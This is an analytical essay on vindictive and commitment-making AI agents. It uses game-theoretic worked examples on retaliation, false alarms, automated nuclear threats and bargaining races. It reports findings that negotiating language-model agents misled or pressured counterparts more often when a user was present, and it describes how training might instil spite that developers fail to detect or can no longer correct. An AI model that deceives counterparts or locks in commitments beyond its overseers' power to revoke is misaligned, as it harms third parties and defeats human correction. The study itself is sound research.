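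Other errors came from biased data. The Soviets had a computer program, VRYAN, for estimating the risk of an American first strike, but they fed it mainly information that confirmed their suspicions. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a second scare in 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. A vindictive agent that remembers slights better than favours could make the same mistake.

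A third party might also cause a false alarm deliberately. Schelling listed mischief among the ways a war could start, and Schwartz and Horowitz mention that hackers could try to start a nuclear war between their enemies. If A will certainly retaliate against B whenever its sensors indicate an attack, anyone who can fool the sensors can make A attack B.

### Whether anyone should be able to call it off

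If A can call off retaliation, it can correct a false alarm. But calling off retaliation would also serve A's original goals after a real attack, so B can expect A to do so. If A cannot call off retaliation, the threat is more credible, but A also cannot stop retaliating when the alarm turns out to be false.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested both halves of this dilemma with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, President Putin would make the final decision, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

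In a survey of 800 members of the public, automation raised respondents' estimates of the chance of a launch if NATO crossed the line by 12.3 percentage points, and of a mistaken launch if NATO held back by more than 13 points. It also raised the share of respondents strongly opposed to crossing the line from 10.9 to 20 percent.

These estimates correspond roughly to *d* and *e*. Since both rose by about the same amount, automation gave NATO no more reason to hold back than before, yet more respondents wanted it to. Perhaps they overlooked the danger that would remain if NATO held back, or assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could help the side making the threat, but this makes sense only if giving in reduces the risk of an accident.

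In a second study, the researchers no longer told respondents that a computer would have the final say. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. They also surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who put the chance of a launch at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without. But the politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. One possible reason is that they were less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with whoever controlled the weapons. Automation may therefore make a threat more effective, but there is only weak evidence that it makes experienced politicians think retaliation is more likely.

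A can keep partial control over retaliation. Suppose *d* is 99 percent, *e* is 1 percent, and A would catch and cancel nine in ten mistaken retaliations. In the original deterrence example, B still holds back if it expects A to cancel up to 56 percent of genuine retaliations. If retaliation means the war with a loss of 60, that limit rises to 94 percent. A threat of very destructive retaliation can therefore deter B even if A would probably cancel it, which may be why nuclear deterrence can work with humans in charge.

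Whoever can cancel the retaliation should ideally do so only if the attack was not real. An overseer with A's original goals has an incentive to declare a real attack a false alarm, because retaliating would set back those goals. A vindictive A has a better incentive, because it wants to hurt real attackers but gains nothing from hurting an innocent B. It therefore has reason to check whether B really attacked, but no reason to cancel once it is sure that B did.

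The stronger A's desire for revenge, *v*, the less carefully it checks whether an attack was real. If A puts the chance that the attack was real at *q*, it retaliates when *qv* is greater than 3. It therefore has to be more than 75 percent sure when *v* is 4, but only more than 7.5 percent sure when *v* is 40. With a *v* of 40, it would retaliate after a single alarm even if only 9 percent of alarms were real, as in the earlier example.

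The first agent would dismiss that alarm, but the longer peace has lasted, the more readily A will also dismiss a real attack, and B may notice this and attack. A program avoids this weakness if it responds to a fixed standard of evidence, however rare attacks have been. Two agents can also agree on the facts but disagree about whether a wrong was done, and better sensors cannot resolve that disagreement.

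### Smaller, slower and better-informed retaliation

A proportionate response limits the damage from a mistake, but to deter B, A must then be better at telling attacks from false alarms. If A retaliates at half strength, A loses 1.5 and B loses 3.5. Since B still gains 3 by attacking, *d* has to exceed *e* by about 86 percentage points instead of 43. The two sides might also replace the fighting with a simulated conflict whose result they both accept.

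Delaying retaliation gives A time to find out whether an alarm was false. Suppose A waits a day and discovers nine out of ten false alarms, but B disables A's weapons during that day in a third of real attacks. The chance of a mistaken retaliation falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per encounter, and from 63 percent to under 10 percent over 100 encounters. The chance that A retaliates after a real attack falls from 99 to 66 percent, which is still enough to deter B. The benefit depends on A surviving the first attack. A software agent could keep backup copies or spread its means of retaliation over many places. But a delay also gives A's owner time to cancel retaliation for a real attack, so B will want to know who could intervene during that day.

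Requiring a second source of evidence looks even better. Suppose A has two independent sensors, each with a *d* of 99 percent and an *e* of 1 percent, and retaliates only if both report an attack. A still detects 98 percent of attacks, but false alarms fall to one encounter in 10,000. If real attacks happen once in a thousand encounters, an alarm from both sensors is about 91 percent likely to be real, so even the agent with a *v* of 4 would act on it.

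The American warning system had some of this redundancy. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how duty officers at lower-level command centres had two sets of displays. One showed data directly from satellites and from the radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles. The other came from NORAD, the North American air defence command, and showed its analysis of data from all the sensors. An attack that appeared in the analysis but not in the direct data would look suspicious.

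The gain is smaller if the two sensors can fail for the same reason. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that triggers both, both give a false alarm in about one encounter in 900, roughly eleven times as often as if they were independent. B could also exploit the rule by blocking just one sensor before attacking.

These measures may also reduce B's temptation to strike first out of fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow as each side worries about what the other fears. Suppose B can launch a surprise attack that leaves A unable to retaliate nine times out of ten. If the war reduces B's payoff by 60, B averages 2 by attacking. B prefers to hold back and get 5 if A never has false alarms. If A's false alarm rate is above 5 percent, B does better to attack, although it would have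 preferred to be left alone. A might then become even quicker to conclude that it is under attack, raising the false alarm rate further.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling also proposed threats whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. Schwartz and Horowitz recount his example of two mountain climbers roped together. A threat to jump is hard to believe, since both would die. But one climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

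An AI agent could set such a risk precisely. Suppose it can retaliate only by starting the war in which each side loses 60. When it detects an attack, it uses a random number to start the war 6 percent of the time. If *d* is 99 percent and *e* is 1 percent, B averages about 4.4 by attacking and nearly 5 by holding back, so it holds back. The chance of a mistaken war in 100 encounters falls from 63 percent to about 6 percent, because most false alarms no longer start a war. If an attacker ignores the threat, A's expected loss from retaliation is less than 4, compared with about 59 if it always retaliated.

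A lottery is therefore useful when A has only one weapon and cannot use it in moderation. If A can retaliate on a smaller scale, a proportionate response gives similar results on average without the small chance of catastrophe.

The lottery makes it less likely that A will have to start a war, but if the draw calls for one, A would still gain 60 by ignoring the result. The threat therefore works only if B believes that A will neither ignore the result nor draw again. The risk of war also has to depend on what B does, because otherwise B can't reduce it by cooperating.

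### When many copies make the same mistake

A developer may run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same trigger for retaliation. Suppose 1,000 copies each face a different agent, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per round. If their errors are independent, about ten copies retaliate by mistake each round. If one shared flaw causes all the errors, no copy retaliates by mistake in about 99 rounds out of 100, and all 1,000 do in the remaining round. The average is ten per round in both cases, but a society that could cope with ten mistaken retaliations at a time might not survive a thousand.

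If one copy of an agent misreads a harmless message as an attack, another copy will probably misread it too, so checking with a second copy hardly lowers *e*. Anyone who finds an input that fools one copy can use it against all of them.

If copies of a vindictive agent deal with each other, one mistaken retaliation can set off others, because it is a real attack on its target. Automated systems can do a lot of damage before people intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but mistaken retaliation might do lasting harm to its victims.

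A developer could give copies separately designed triggers, or require agreement from a system built by someone else before they retaliate. It could also limit how many copies may retaliate before a person has checked the evidence, though B might then attack more copies than are allowed to respond. If the copies encounter the flaw at different times, the developer can learn of it from the first failure and fix the rest with one correction. But this works only if the developer can still change the copies' code, and a developer that has made retaliation irrevocable to convince B may have given up that ability.

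## What happens when every agent or developer installs the disposition

If a vindictive disposition benefits one agent, others will probably copy it, and the benefit may then disappear. The outcome depends mainly on what triggers the disposition. If agents retaliate only when attacked, they can all have the disposition and be safer, but if they retaliate against those who refuse their demands, they endanger each other.

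Suppose that agents decide whether to install the disposition before they meet, and that each can then read the other's. In the division example, two agents without it share equally, because neither can make a larger demand believable. In the deterrence example, each agent now meets the other twice, once as the possible victim and once as the possible attacker, and attacking takes effort that lowers the attacker's payoff by 1. A's payoffs are then as follows:

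| What the disposition does | Neither has it | Only A has it | Only B has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers attacks (total for two meetings)** | 14 | 17 | 12 | 15 |
| **Backs demands, and a fight leaves each side with −5** | 5 | 8 | 2 | −5 |
| **Backs demands, and a fight leaves each side with 3** | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

### When everyone answers attacks

Installing a disposition to retaliate against attacks raises A's total by 3 whatever B does. Both agents therefore install it. Neither then attacks or retaliates, and each gets 15, which is 1 more than if neither had installed it.

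The gain of 1 is the effort that the agents no longer spend on attacking. In the original example, attacking takes no effort and only moves 3 from one agent to the other. Agents that swapped roles would then get 15 whether everyone was vindictive or nobody was. So universal deterrence benefits everyone only if attacks waste something, as theft and war usually do.

False alarms reduce this benefit. Suppose each agent retaliates by mistake in a fraction *e* of peaceful meetings, and each mistake lowers the retaliator's payoff by 3 and the victim's by 7. Every agent plays both roles, so each agent's payoff falls to 15 − 10*e*, which is less than 14 once *e* passes 10 percent. But agents will still install the disposition, because the retaliator bears only 3 of the 10 lost. When *e* is 20 percent, two vindictive agents get 13 each, and if only one gives up the disposition, its payoff drops to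 10.6. Because most of the loss from a mistake falls on the victim, a designer also has too little incentive to pay for better sensors.

### When everyone backs demands

A disposition that backs demands gains A 3 against an agent that lacks it. Against another agent that has it, A gets −5, when it could have had 2 without the disposition. If agents do not know whom they will meet, there is an equilibrium with the same figures as when preferences are hidden. Each agent installs the disposition with probability 0.3 and expects 4.1 instead of 5, and 9 percent of meetings end in a fight. The fights account for the whole loss, because the two agents still divide 10 between them in every other meeting.

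In other equilibria, one agent installs the disposition and the other gives way. Which agent gets the 8 may depend on which commits first.

In Miller and colleagues' example of two agents splitting $100, an agent that cannot bear to receive less than 80 percent will probably get $80. If both agents have this disposition, they both get nothing. This is the division example in dollars, except that a fight leaves each side with zero instead of a loss. Because a fight is less harmful here, more agents install the disposition. In the mixed equilibrium, each does so with probability 0.6, and 36 percent of negotiations fail. Each agent averages $32, compared with $50 from an even split.

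A smaller demand would do less damage. If the disposition made an agent insist on only $60, a fifth of agents would install it, 4 percent of negotiations would fail, and everyone would average $48. But the smaller demand is unlikely to last. An agent that insisted on $80 in that population would average $64, because four fifths of the others would give way. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, the economist Tore Ellingsen found in 1997 that preferences for aggressive bargaining can survive evolution in a similar game, in which each player names the share it wants.

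Now suppose that a fight leaves each side with 3, perhaps because it is a long argument that wastes 4 of the 10. Installing the disposition is then better whatever the other agent does, since A gets 8 instead of 5 against an agent without it and 3 instead of 2 against an agent with it. The choice of dispositions has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents install the disposition and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if neither did.

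Software agents may often be in this position. A standoff between two purchasing programs might only waste some computing time and delay a delivery, which is too small a loss to deter either side from installing the disposition. If a fight left each side with −95, only 3 percent of agents would install it, and all agents would average 4.91. However, 9 meetings in 10,000 would end in such a fight, and a large population would soon have many of them.

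### Why a developer might want a harder agent

Most people will use agents that a company has built, so companies will make many of these choices. Their customers want agents that do well for them, and when an agent bargains hard, someone else bears the loss.

Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect this to produce an "arms race" in the commitments that assistants make. In their example, Rita and Robert are meeting for dinner. She likes Japanese food, he likes Italian, and each has an assistant that can book a table. If Rita's assistant commits to a Japanese restaurant first, Robert must go along or stay at home. For customers, the most successful assistants will be those that commit fastest and hardest. Robert may come to trust Rita less, and neither may realise that her assistant is the cause. Gabriel and colleagues worry more about elected representatives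 who use such assistants to divide public money.

There is some evidence that agents earn more by negotiating harder. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations between language models. In some, one side's user (another language model) advised its agent and approved the deal. In the others, both agents had only a written description of what their users wanted. Agents with a user present earned 13.7 percent more on average. They opened more aggressively in some games and more often presented a user's mild preferences as fixed limits, which is a way of faking a commitment. The gain was 36 percent in one game about the price of a single good, 26 percent when the two sides split $100, 12 percent in the sale of a bicycle and 1 percent in the sale of a used car. It disappeared in two games where both sides could gain by swapping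 items that they valued differently.

Toughness may explain only part of this, because users who sent only neutral replies brought no gain. Also, only one side had a user, so the experiment measures the advantage of having a user when the other side does not.

A hard agent risks getting no deal at all. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that then played about 120,000 negotiations against each other. When the agents reached a deal, dominant ones claimed more of the value and warm ones less. But warm agents reached deals more often, and in negotiations over several issues they earned more overall. All the agents ran on one small model that is now old, so the result may not hold for current systems. It suggests that a market full of hard agents would leave some room for softer ones, as in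 the version of the division example where fights are severe.

A developer with many customers has another reason for restraint, because its agents also meet each other. Suppose its agents make up a share *m* of the market and all have the demanding disposition, while its rivals' agents do not. If a fight leaves each side with −5, its agents average 8 − 13*m*, so the developer gains only if its share is below 23 percent. If a fight leaves each side with 3, they average 8 − 5*m*, and the limit rises to 60 percent.

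But agents that can read each other's code can recognise agents from the same developer. The developer could have its agents share equally with each other and insist against everyone else, which would raise their average above 5 as long as it had any rivals to exploit. If two developers split the market equally and both did this, their customers would average 4 when fights are mild and 0 when they are severe.

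### Vindictiveness that nobody chose

Agents could also become vindictive without any developer wanting it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes four ways training could select for spite, and the same pressures could affect many developers at once.

Spite can be valuable as a commitment during training. If agents practise on games like the division example, one that doesn't mind conflict will get more concessions and a higher score, but only if the other agents can somehow perceive its motive.

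Training can also reward harm directly, even if nobody perceives the motive behind it. Suppose an agent in the division example meets an opponent that insists. If the developer rewards points, the agent learns to yield, because 2 is better than −5. But if the developer discards whichever agent scores lower, selection favours fighting, because an agent that yields loses by 2 to 8, while one that fights ties at −5.

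An agent that learns by imitating people may pick up their habits of revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites findings that people in laboratory games take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again, and that they base the punishment more on the offence than on how the punishment will affect future behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that models might learn other human biases that impede negotiation, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss, or judging fairness in one's own favour. This last bias would be especially harmful in a vindictive agent, because it would judge itself wronged more often.

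The remaining possibility is that training generalises badly. An agent might learn a modest, useful tendency to punish that becomes much harsher in situations its training did not cover.

Training may also fail to correct harsh punishments because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an agent never has to carry out a threat that deters everyone. While B stays away, A scores 10 whether it would respond to an attack by lowering B's payoff by 7 or by 700. The difference appears only after the developer has released the agent and someone attacks it or one of its sensors fails.

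Random mistakes during training would provoke some retaliation, which would provide some correction. But A's score would fall only by what A itself loses. If A lost no more by ruining B than by punishing B mildly, training on A's score would not favor the milder punishment.

Developers might not notice the problem if they monitor only their customers' earnings. Pan and colleagues found that agents with a user present misled or pressured the other side about twice as often, and that this misconduct was unrelated to how much the agents earned.

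Hammond and colleagues accept that cooperation often depends on someone being willing to punish defectors. They consider vengefulness a crude way to do this and think carefully calibrated punishment would probably work better. Competition may not favour agents that calibrate their punishment, though, because the customer who chooses an agent bears little of the damage when it punishes excessively.

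### Disarming alone

Once every agent has the disposition, an agent that gives it up alone may be worse off. If the disposition answers attacks, the agent's total falls from 15 to 12. If the disposition backs demands and fights are mild, the agent's payoff falls from 3 to 2. The agent gains only when fights are severe, because it then gets 2 instead of −5, though its opponent gets 8. Gabriel and colleagues warn that cooperation can be easier to lose than to restore. When fights are mild, a single agent that installs the disposition gives its opponents a reason to install it too, but a single agent that removes it gives them no reason to remove theirs.

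The Center on Long-Term Risk has a similar worry about its own proposals. If an AI shares human values and developers make it less spiteful, for instance by changing how they score it in training, competitors with worse values may offer it worse deals. The Center expects this effect to be small, because it doubts other agents would know enough about the AI's preferences, or be free enough of earlier commitments, to respond much. It also thinks its proposals would matter most when developers have failed to give an AI human values, and then a worse deal for the AI would not be a loss for humans.

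If the Center is right that others barely respond to an agent's disposition, disarming may even be an advantage. Suppose only a tenth of attackers notice A's disposition. By the earlier formula, a vindictive A then averages 4.6 in the original deterrence example, while an ordinary A gets 7. This argument is weaker for transparent agents, because they show others their goals, which the Center expects others not to know. A transparent agent therefore probably has more to lose by disarming.

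Ao and Wu (2026) study a more extreme kind of disarmament in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model, people face a prisoner's dilemma and can choose an AI that always cooperates or one that can either cooperate or defect. Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if the other side will. Everyone can see which AI the other person uses, but not which type of person they are.

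Suppose players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators make up 40 percent of the population and value mutual cooperation at 4 instead of 2. Without the constrained AI, they are too few to trust each other, so everyone defects and gets 1. When it is available, half of the conditional cooperators adopt it, because other conditional cooperators will then cooperate with them. Measured by the original payoffs, conditional cooperators still average 1, but selfish people now average 1.4 by exploiting the adopters.

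Ao and Wu assume that types with higher payoffs become more common, so conditional cooperators decline. The constrained AI creates all the new cooperation, but its success reduces the share of conditional cooperators, the people who want it. With these numbers, nobody uses the constrained AI once conditional cooperators fall to a quarter of the population.

This AI cannot defect even against a defector, so it gives up self-defence along with aggression. An agent that stopped making demands but could still respond to attacks would be harder to exploit.

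### Agreements, standards and liability

An agent gains at most 3 by installing a disposition that backs demands, whichever kind of fight it risks, so a penalty of more than 3 would remove the incentive. If inspectors caught only half of the cases, the penalty would have to exceed 6. Gabriel and colleagues suggest this approach for problems that a law can settle. A regulator would limit what assistants may do, or practitioners would agree on limits, and penalties would leave no provider better off for breaking them. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that such rules could cover every conflict between private and common interests, because many of these conflicts depend too much on context.

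Cheating on such an agreement would be difficult to hide. An agent gains nothing from a disposition to extort if nobody knows about it, so a cheat has to reveal it to the people it wants to pressure, and they can report it. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about AIs that agree not to change their goals, but note that an AI might show the change to only one neighbour. That neighbour might be too frightened to report it.

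Developers could also enforce an agreement themselves if fights are mild. A developer that broke the agreement would gain an extra 3 per round until its rivals noticed and did the same, after which it would get 3 per round instead of 5. It would expect to lose overall if it expected at least two later rounds for each unnoticed round. An agreement is therefore most likely to break down when detection is slow, or when a developer thinks one round will decide the whole contest.

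Ao and Wu point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already publish different rules about what their models will refuse to do and what customers can adjust. Hammond and colleagues expect private companies to do too little about such risks unless they adopt common protocols, because each company bears only part of the harm. They suggest that development standards could warn against training agents together in settings that reward strategic behaviour and deception. They are less sure what outright restrictions should contain, and note that governments would struggle to control open-source agents after release or to coordinate rules across countries.

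A standard would also have to distinguish between answering attacks and backing demands. If it banned both, agents in the deterrence example would get 14 instead of 15. Hammond and colleagues observe that an agent can use commitments to threaten others or defend itself against threats. A vindictive agent with a self-serving idea of what it deserves will describe its demands as self-defence, so the standard would need to define an attack without relying on the agent's sense of grievance.

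Liability could reduce the need for revenge. If B had to repay the 3 it took, it would end up with 4 after an attack, less than the 5 it gets by staying away. A would then be safe without a disposition to retaliate. But someone would have to enforce the repayment, and agents are most likely to want revenge where there is no such enforcement.

Making owners pay for mistaken retaliation would also give them a reason to buy better sensors. An agent's owner would bear all 10 of the loss from a false alarm instead of 3, and would install the disposition only if *e* was below 30 percent. That limit is an improvement but is still too high, because universal adoption does more harm than good when *e* is above 10 percent. The two thresholds differ because A gains 3 by deterring an attack, but B loses the 2 it would have gained by attacking, so the net gain is only 1.

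Hammond and colleagues identify two obstacles to holding anyone legally liable. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable, and there is little case law on what they should expect from AI agents. When several agents contribute to the harm, courts also have to divide the responsibility, although existing rules that let a victim recover the full amount from any one wrongdoer might help. The first obstacle is more serious when the disposition arose by accident in training, because a developer that never looked for vindictiveness could argue that it had no reason to expect any, which would reward it for not testing. A legal duty to test agents for spite before release would make that defence harder to use.

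## The race to commit first

In the division example, an agent that has visibly committed to insisting gets 8, because the other agent then does best to yield and take 2. Each agent would therefore like to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could push AI systems to commit before they have thought enough about what they are committing to. One commitment he worries about is a resolution to punish anyone who bullies them.

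### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them consequentialists, and for his purposes this means that they don't care how a situation came about, even if someone created it in order to exploit them. The argument goes as follows:

1. A consequentialist gives way to any commitment it already knows about, as B does when it knows that A will insist.
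2. A consequentialist also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating.
3. Each agent therefore gains by committing itself before it learns what the other has done. Once it knows of the other's commitment, it can only adapt.
4. More thought would lead to better commitments, but it would also give the other agent a chance to commit first. So each agent commits sooner than it otherwise would.
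5. If both commit in ignorance of each other, the result may be a disaster for both, as when two drivers playing Chicken both throw out their steering wheels.

Kokotajlo calls such agents both cowards and bullies because they give in to threats and also make them. Concern for their reputation usually restrains them, since a child who hands over his lunch money today can expect the same demand tomorrow, but it may not when the stakes of a single encounter are high.

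A vindictive agent cares who wronged whom, so it is not a consequentialist in this sense. It gives in less easily, which protects it from bullies. But making itself vindictive is also a commitment, and the agent gains most by doing it before it knows whom it will face.

Winning the race to commit first depends on what each agent knows when it commits, not on clock time. If A predicts in January that B will commit in June to insisting, and so plans to yield, B has won even though it acts five months later. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, neither has won. An agent can therefore gain by staying ignorant, so it may avoid studying an opponent whose commitments it would have to respect.

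### Updatelessness as a reason to commit early

Kokotajlo thinks agents have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from some earlier point, so becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk also treats resolving to decide this way in future as a commitment.

Suppose A must choose between always insisting and always yielding. It believes that 80 percent of its opponents will read its policy and respond to it, while the rest will insist regardless. Insisting is worth 8 against the responsive opponents and −5 against the others, an average of 5.4. Yielding is worth only 2, because every opponent will then insist. A therefore adopts a policy of insisting, and to benefit from that policy it must keep insisting even when it meets an opponent that won't yield.

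If B starts with the same beliefs, it adopts the same policy, and the two end at (−5, −5) even though neither has made a mistake in its reasoning. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point against the view that updatelessness solves the problem. Updatelessness can prevent commitments that overlook something obvious, but two updateless agents that each refuse to take the other's demand into account are still playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

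### Two definitions of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about commitment races for a while, and each then modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks that nobody should demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives them, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so they go to war when they meet years later.

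The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two well-known proposals for dividing things fairly. The Nash solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The two solutions pick the same division in simple cases, but not always.

Suppose A and B have to divide 12 units of computing time and get nothing if they fail to agree. A gains 1 from every unit it gets, but B can use only 6.

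| | A gets | B gets | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 6 | 6 | The product, 36, is the highest possible |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 8 | 4 | Each gets two thirds of its maximum (12 for A, 6 for B) |

If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, it asks for 8 of the 12 units and regards any request above 4 as bullying. If B follows Nash, it asks for 6 and regards any request above 6 as bullying. Each sees the other as a bully and retaliates, so a disagreement over 2 units may lead them to destroy all 12 and more.

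If the standards were swapped, A would ask for 6 and B for 4, leaving 2 units over. The clash therefore happens only when each agent holds the standard that favours it. Agents that choose a standard before they know whom they will meet might end up there by bad luck. But an agent that knows it will always benefit from more computing time can expect Kalai-Smorodinsky to favour it in many disputes, and may sincerely come to think that rule fairer.

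The war in this example depends on the heavy punishment as well as the disagreement. Two agents that walked away from unfair offers would lose only the 12 units.

### Demands for 60 percent

Agents can also clash even when they fully understand each other's standards. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may do so before either learns that the other has locked in its demand.

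How often this happens depends on how fast they verify and how much they hurry. Suppose each AI commits at a random moment within a ten-hour period, and verification takes an hour. They clash if they commit within an hour of each other, which happens 19 percent of the time. If a clash destroys the resource, each gets 40.5 percent of it on average, barely more than the 40 percent it could get by always conceding. Now suppose both hurry and commit within the first two hours. The chance of a clash rises to 75 percent and the average share falls to 12.5 percent, even though verification still takes an hour.

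The Center doubts it would be enough for each AI to demand 60 percent but drop the demand on discovering an incompatible one, because an AI might expect others to exploit such a clause by making high demands. If A's demand is revocable and B's is not, B gets 60 percent and A gets 40. If both are revocable, they have to negotiate and might get 50 each. So each AI has a reason to make its own demand irrevocable if it thinks the other probably hasn't.

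### What conflict requires in economic models

Economists have studied incompatible commitments since *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) formalized Schelling's ideas. In its model, two players announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing.

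Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reworks the model for the case where backing down carries either no penalty or, with probability *q*, a penalty larger than the whole prize. For any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of disagreement is *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

The reason is easiest to see in a version where both players learn both costs before deciding whether to back down. Suppose *q* is 30 percent and B demands half. A can get half by demanding the same. If A demands nearly everything instead, there are three possibilities:

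- In 21 percent of cases, only B can afford to back down, and A gets almost the whole prize.
- In 9 percent, neither can, and A gets nothing.
- In the other 70 percent, A can back down and still get at least half.

A averages about 56 percent or more, so the fair demands don't last. When *q* is 60 percent, the same gamble may yield only 44 percent, so fair demands can be stable. More reliable commitments can therefore support moderate demands, but if both players make extreme demands, they fail to agree more often.

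Conflict in this model depends on an all-or-nothing cost of backing down. Dutta also studies costs that can take any value in a range and that players observe with a little noise. If both players face the same uncertain cost, they always reach an agreement. A larger demand leaves less for the other player, who is then less willing to concede, so the player with the more moderate demand tends to win. Commitments written in code are probably closer to the all-or-nothing case, since an agent either can delete the instruction or can't.

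Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, and in a further article in 2008, reach a bleaker conclusion. Their players can stay flexible or pay a small amount to make an irrevocable demand. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, explains why moderate demands disappear. Suppose two flexible players split the prize equally. Nobody would pay to demand half or less, because staying flexible is better. Once nobody makes such demands, demanding 60 percent is also a mistake, because it gets 60 percent from a flexible opponent and nothing from a committed one. A player does better against both by demanding everything with probability 0.6 and otherwise staying flexible, which averages 80 percent against a flexible opponent.

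The remaining choices are to demand everything or stay flexible. In two of the equilibria, one player takes the whole prize. In the symmetric equilibrium, if committing carries a penalty of 1 percent of the prize, each player demands everything 98 percent of the time. They conflict 96 percent of the time, and each averages 1 percent of the prize. If the penalty is 20 percent, conflict falls to 36 percent and the average rises to 20 percent. A smaller penalty for committing therefore leaves both players worse off in this equilibrium.

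Ellingsen and Miettinen find that both players demand everything if commitment attempts sometimes fail. Suppose each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time. Against an opponent that demands everything, a flexible player averages 5 percent of the prize, while a player that also demands everything averages 9.5 percent before subtracting the cost of trying. If that cost is low enough, both players try to commit, and 81 percent of negotiations fail because both attempts succeed.

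*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lists the conditions for this last result. Players must make their commitments before negotiations begin, the commitments must be irreversible, making them must reduce a player's payoff only slightly, and their success must be uncertain. When Miettinen and Perea let commitments lapse after each round of offers, the players agree immediately. Pei finds another exception when patient players bargain repeatedly and each division becomes the default for the next. In some equilibria, both players then demand exactly half almost every time.

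More parties can make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, but that every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. Under majority rule, a player who holds out for too much is less of a problem because the others can make a deal without that player.

People seem to handle these situations better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people played the ultimatum game with 12 euros. A rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, both players could first bind themselves to a minimum share. The researchers' favoured theory predicted that responders would bind themselves to 10 euros. Instead, both sides mostly committed to an equal split, and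 in later rounds they wasted almost nothing. This is encouraging, but the equal split was an obvious point to agree on, and the division of computing time between A and B has no such point.

### Whether capable agents would wait

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI that foresees all this may commit while it still knows too little, because it weighs the benefits of more thought against the loss of influence over others. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a pot grow or grab the larger share. Both would gain by waiting, but each wants to grab just before the other does.

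DiGiovanni adds that skill at other problems may not carry over to this one. Conditional code can secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma because both players want that outcome, but in a bargaining problem they want different outcomes, and each may be competent enough to press for its own. There may also be no single best way to bargain, because what works depends on the opponents an agent expects. Agents with different histories could therefore reason well and still reach incompatible policies. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks many of the usual reasons for expecting this are bad.

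Waiting can also mean losing a good agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share the same uncertainty. Two agents that don't know which of them will become stronger might agree to share what they gain. Once they know, the stronger one has less reason to agree. A general rule against early commitments would prevent such agreements as well as dangerous commitments.

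### Whether there is any deadline

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), disputes that agents need to commit quickly. If committing "first" means committing before learning what the other agent has done, an agent can think about bargaining for as long as it likes, commit, and only then read the other agent's code. An opponent gains nothing by committing quickly if nobody looks at its commitment until later.

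The agents could still choose incompatible demands, so the post proposes a graded punishment for overlaps. Each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves over, then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 percent, each finishes with 47. If both demand 60, each finishes with 20, which is still better than nothing. An agent that demands 60 from one that demands 50 gets only 40, when it could have had 50 by demanding 50.

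Without the extra half point, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk to itself, because the other would only reduce the first agent's share to what it could have had by asking for less. The penalty is retaliation for a wrong, but its formula limits the damage when the two sides disagree slightly.

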